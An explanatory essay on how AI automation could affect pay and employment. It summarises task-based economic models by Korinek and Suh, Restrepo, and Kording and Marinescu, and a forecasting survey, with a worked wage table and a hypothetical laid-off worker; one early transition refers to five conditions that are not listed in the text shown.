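AI hasn't yet replaced most computer-based work. But economists, AI experts and accomplished forecasters surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026 expected it to become much more capable by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Greater capability won't translate directly into layoffs, because an employer can't replace a whole job with AI unless the AI can also handle the hardest parts of that job.

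Four of the five conditions fail completely in this case. Accountants, programmers and clerks would all lose work for the same reason, in very large numbers and in quick succession. The remaining condition, that other jobs exist, holds only for work that requires a body or a human presence. Maria could still become a care worker, but not a receptionist at a firm that uses AI to answer its calls.

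AI would also change the direction of these moves. *Technology and Labor Markets* (Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2025) matched patents to occupations' tasks and found that twentieth-century technology consistently shifted demand towards better-educated and better-paid work. Its model predicts that AI will partly reverse this shift. A typist displaced in 1985 could hope to enter a growing office occupation, but the occupations that grow after AI may pay less than the ones people leave. The past losses of workers who moved to lower-paid occupations are therefore more relevant than the average loss.

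Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, study what happens to pay when AI automates information work before physical work. They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers work that people can do remotely by processing information, and a physical sector. The sectors depend on each other. Unlimited legal advice and building plans are worth little without people and machines to construct the buildings, so the benefit of adding more AI levels off. AI also gets cheaper much faster than physical machinery, which pushes people towards physical work.

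Automation could raise or lower pay, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A new economic model of AI and automation* (2026). More people competing for physical jobs lowers pay, but higher output raises it. In the main simulation, wages rise at first and then fall as automation continues. Pay can fall only if the share of people working in the intelligence sector shrinks, so forecasters could watch that share. Even if it shrinks, pay may not fall, because output may grow enough to make up for it.

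Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show how pay could collapse even if some work still needs people. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is their term for AI that can perform every task humans can. They break work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine would need. Machines can do every task below a threshold, and the threshold rises over time. Producing anything requires all the tasks, so people are well paid as long as human labour is what holds production back. In the model, this is true while

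K / L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

Here K is the amount of capital (machines, buildings and computers), L is the number of workers, and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. Korinek and Suh start with 4.6 units of capital per worker and 61 percent of tasks automated. They chose these values to match the share of income that workers receive today, so 61 percent isn't a measurement. If capital stayed fixed, people would lose their advantage at 82 percent (4.6 / 5.6). Their equations then give the following results, with the starting values set to 100:

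| Share of tasks automated | Output | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 100 |
| 70% | 119 | 83 |
| 80% | 131 | 44 |
| 82% or more | 131 | 36 |

Pay falls because displaced workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks. Once machines can do 82 percent of tasks, there are too many people for the remaining tasks, and some have to compete directly with machines.

In reality, firms would invest in more machines, which would make the remaining human tasks scarce again and raise pay. The effect on pay depends on whether automation or investment moves faster. In one simulated scenario, AI automates a large share of tasks within a few years but never automates a long tail of difficult ones. Pay collapses at first and starts growing again around year nine, when investment has caught up. If Maria lost her job at 45, as the collapse began, she would be about 54 before pay started to recover. A layoff study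 would miss most of her loss because it would compare her with people who kept their jobs, and their pay would have collapsed too.

Rising pay beforehand wouldn't rule this out. In another example, with ten units of capital per worker and tasks that depend more strongly on one another, pay rises until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks. It then falls about 85 percent by the time they can do 91 percent.

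### If AI can do nearly all work more cheaply than people

Past layoffs would stop being a guide if displaced workers had no other occupation to enter where people keep an advantage. Adjusting the estimates for age, tenure or the speed of change wouldn't fix this. There would also be no workers with safe jobs to compare them with. If everyone's pay fell from 100 to 36, a worker laid off in the first year and one laid off in the fifth would soon earn the same. The measured long-run loss from the earlier layoff would be zero, although both workers had lost 64 percent of their pay.

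Korinek and Suh simulate full automation in 20 years and in 5. In the 20-year scenario, pay grows slightly at first, then collapses before machines can do everything. In the 5-year scenario, pay collapses after about three years. Output eventually grows by 18 percent a year, but pay stays at its new low level and nearly all the gains go to the owners of capital. The collapse depends on human work having a maximum difficulty that machines eventually reach, not on how much people save. If there are always enough harder tasks left, and investment keeps up, pay can rise forever.

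*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) also assumes that AI can eventually do all work, but reaches a less bleak conclusion about pay. Computing power is limited at any moment, so using it to replace a person means not using it for something else. If the computing needed to do an hour of Maria's work costs $20, an employer will pay her up to $20 for that hour. Her pay stays above zero but stops growing with the economy. As computing power expands, workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero.

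Yet Restrepo argues that workers as a group earn at least as much as before AGI. A small group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. If that raised total output, a competitive economy would already be doing it. Since it isn't, these workers must be producing and earning at least as much where they are. The argument applies only to workers' combined earnings, so some people can still lose heavily while others gain.

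The argument requires computing power and human skill to be the only scarce inputs. If production also needs land or energy, people in the zone would have to outbid AI firms for them and might end up poorer. The same requirement explains much of the disagreement with Korinek and Suh, in whose model workers need capital. With their starting values, full automation roughly triples the cost of renting a machine, from 0.16 to 0.50 per unit, and workers producing in the old way could no longer cover it. Restrepo notes that AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy, which would limit the damage. Which result is closer to the truth therefore depends more on how scarce other inputs become than on what AI can do.

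Restrepo's model also gives two very different paths to the same end. If computing power is the bottleneck, firms automate each kind of work gradually and total pay rises throughout. If computing power is plentiful and the bottleneck is knowing how to automate, firms automate a kind of work as soon as someone finds out how. Pay for a skill then drops suddenly when AI becomes able to do the last task that only people with that skill could do. Until then, those people may earn unusually high pay, so their earnings just before the drop are a poor baseline for measuring their loss.

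### Could new work keep people employed?

Many economists expect none of this to happen soon. Kording and Marinescu summarise a common view among them in *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*. In this view, AI takes over some jobs, new ones appear, and people become more productive, so the economy grows slightly faster than before. History supports this view. Schmidt and colleagues found that when an industry gained more relevant patents, employment across its occupations tended to grow. Technology that took over only a few of an occupation's tasks also did less harm, because workers could concentrate on the rest.

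The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave very rapid AI progress a 14 percent chance. They expected the share of Americans working or looking for work to stay close to its historical trend until 2030. Even if AI came to surpass people at many mental and physical tasks, they expected that share to fall only from 62 to 55 percent by 2050. AI would cause about half of that drop, or about 10 million lost jobs over more than two decades. Some may have changed their minds since the survey closed.

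Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs mostly combine old tasks in new ways. A prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI systems, decides what result to aim for, drafts a text, reads the output and judges whether to try again. People did all of these tasks long before the job existed. If AI can already do each task, it can do the new job as soon as the job is created.

New work therefore protects people only if it includes something that AI can't do as cheaply, or that customers want a person to do. Past machines always left such work, because a loom or a telephone switch couldn't learn the jobs it helped to create. Demand for human service may also last. Korinek and Suh find that if societies reserve enough roles for people, such as judges and priests, pay can keep growing even after machines could do everything. Nobody knows how many such roles there would be, and we can't estimate the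 number from layoff records, because past workers never had to rely on reserved roles.
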